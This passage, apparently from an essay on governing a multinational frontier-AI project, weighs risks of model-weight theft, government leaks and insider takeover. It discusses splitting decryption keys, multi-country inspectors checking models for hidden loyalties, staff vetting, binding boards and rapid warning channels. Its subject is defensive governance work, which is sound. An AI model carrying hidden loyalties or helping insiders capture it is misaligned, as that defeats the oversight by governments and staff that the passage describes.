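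Dividing the decryption key among the founders, as MacAskill proposes, eases this trade-off for stored copies of the model. If a thief needs six of nine parts and has a 5% chance of getting each, the chance of getting enough is about one in a million. The founders would have to look after the parts, since losing four would lock everyone out, but a key is much easier to hide than a data centre. The scheme does much less to protect a model that is running.

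Hastings-Woodhouse warns that outsiders could steal a model while its developers are still using it only internally, and that the developers themselves could misuse it. She cites RAND research suggesting that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help. A joint project would have that help from several governments, but each would also bring its own staff and its own risk of spying.

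If each of nine governments had a 3% chance of leaking an important secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 24%. The best way to reduce this risk is to let governments vote on whether to release a model after reading the test results, without giving them access to the weights or training code. But members who see only test results have to trust whoever wrote them.

### Taking control from inside

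Theft leaves a project with its own copy of the model, but someone who secretly controls the original may end up with everything. Merging projects makes this kind of takeover less likely but much more dangerous. Suppose there are five separate projects and insiders have a 2% chance of capturing each. The chance that they capture at least one is nearly 10%, but four other projects of similar strength could expose or resist the captured one. If there is only one project, the chance is 2%, but no rival is left to expose or resist it.

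A joint project can recover some of the protection that rivals provide. Inspectors from three countries could each examine a model for hidden loyalties before it goes into use. If each had a 30% chance of missing one and they worked independently, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. That figure is only realistic if the inspectors use different methods and have their own access to the model. Giving them access would conflict with keeping few people near the weights, but they have one of the strongest cases for being let in.

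MAGIC relies more on vetting its staff. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the checks on the finances, psychological fitness and personal connections of scientists at nuclear facilities. Such checks may catch an employee with debts or a foreign handler, but they are less likely to stop the project's director, who might have approved them. To guard against the director, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends an anonymous channel for technical staff to raise objections, a board with binding powers, and a way for staff as well as leaders to order an emergency pause.

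A warning also has to arrive in time. Hastings-Woodhouse uses CRITIC as a model, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A joint project would need to alert nine governments, preferably without going through the people under suspicion. If the message went first to Washington and the danger was an American takeover, the other eight governments might not hear about it until the weights were gone.
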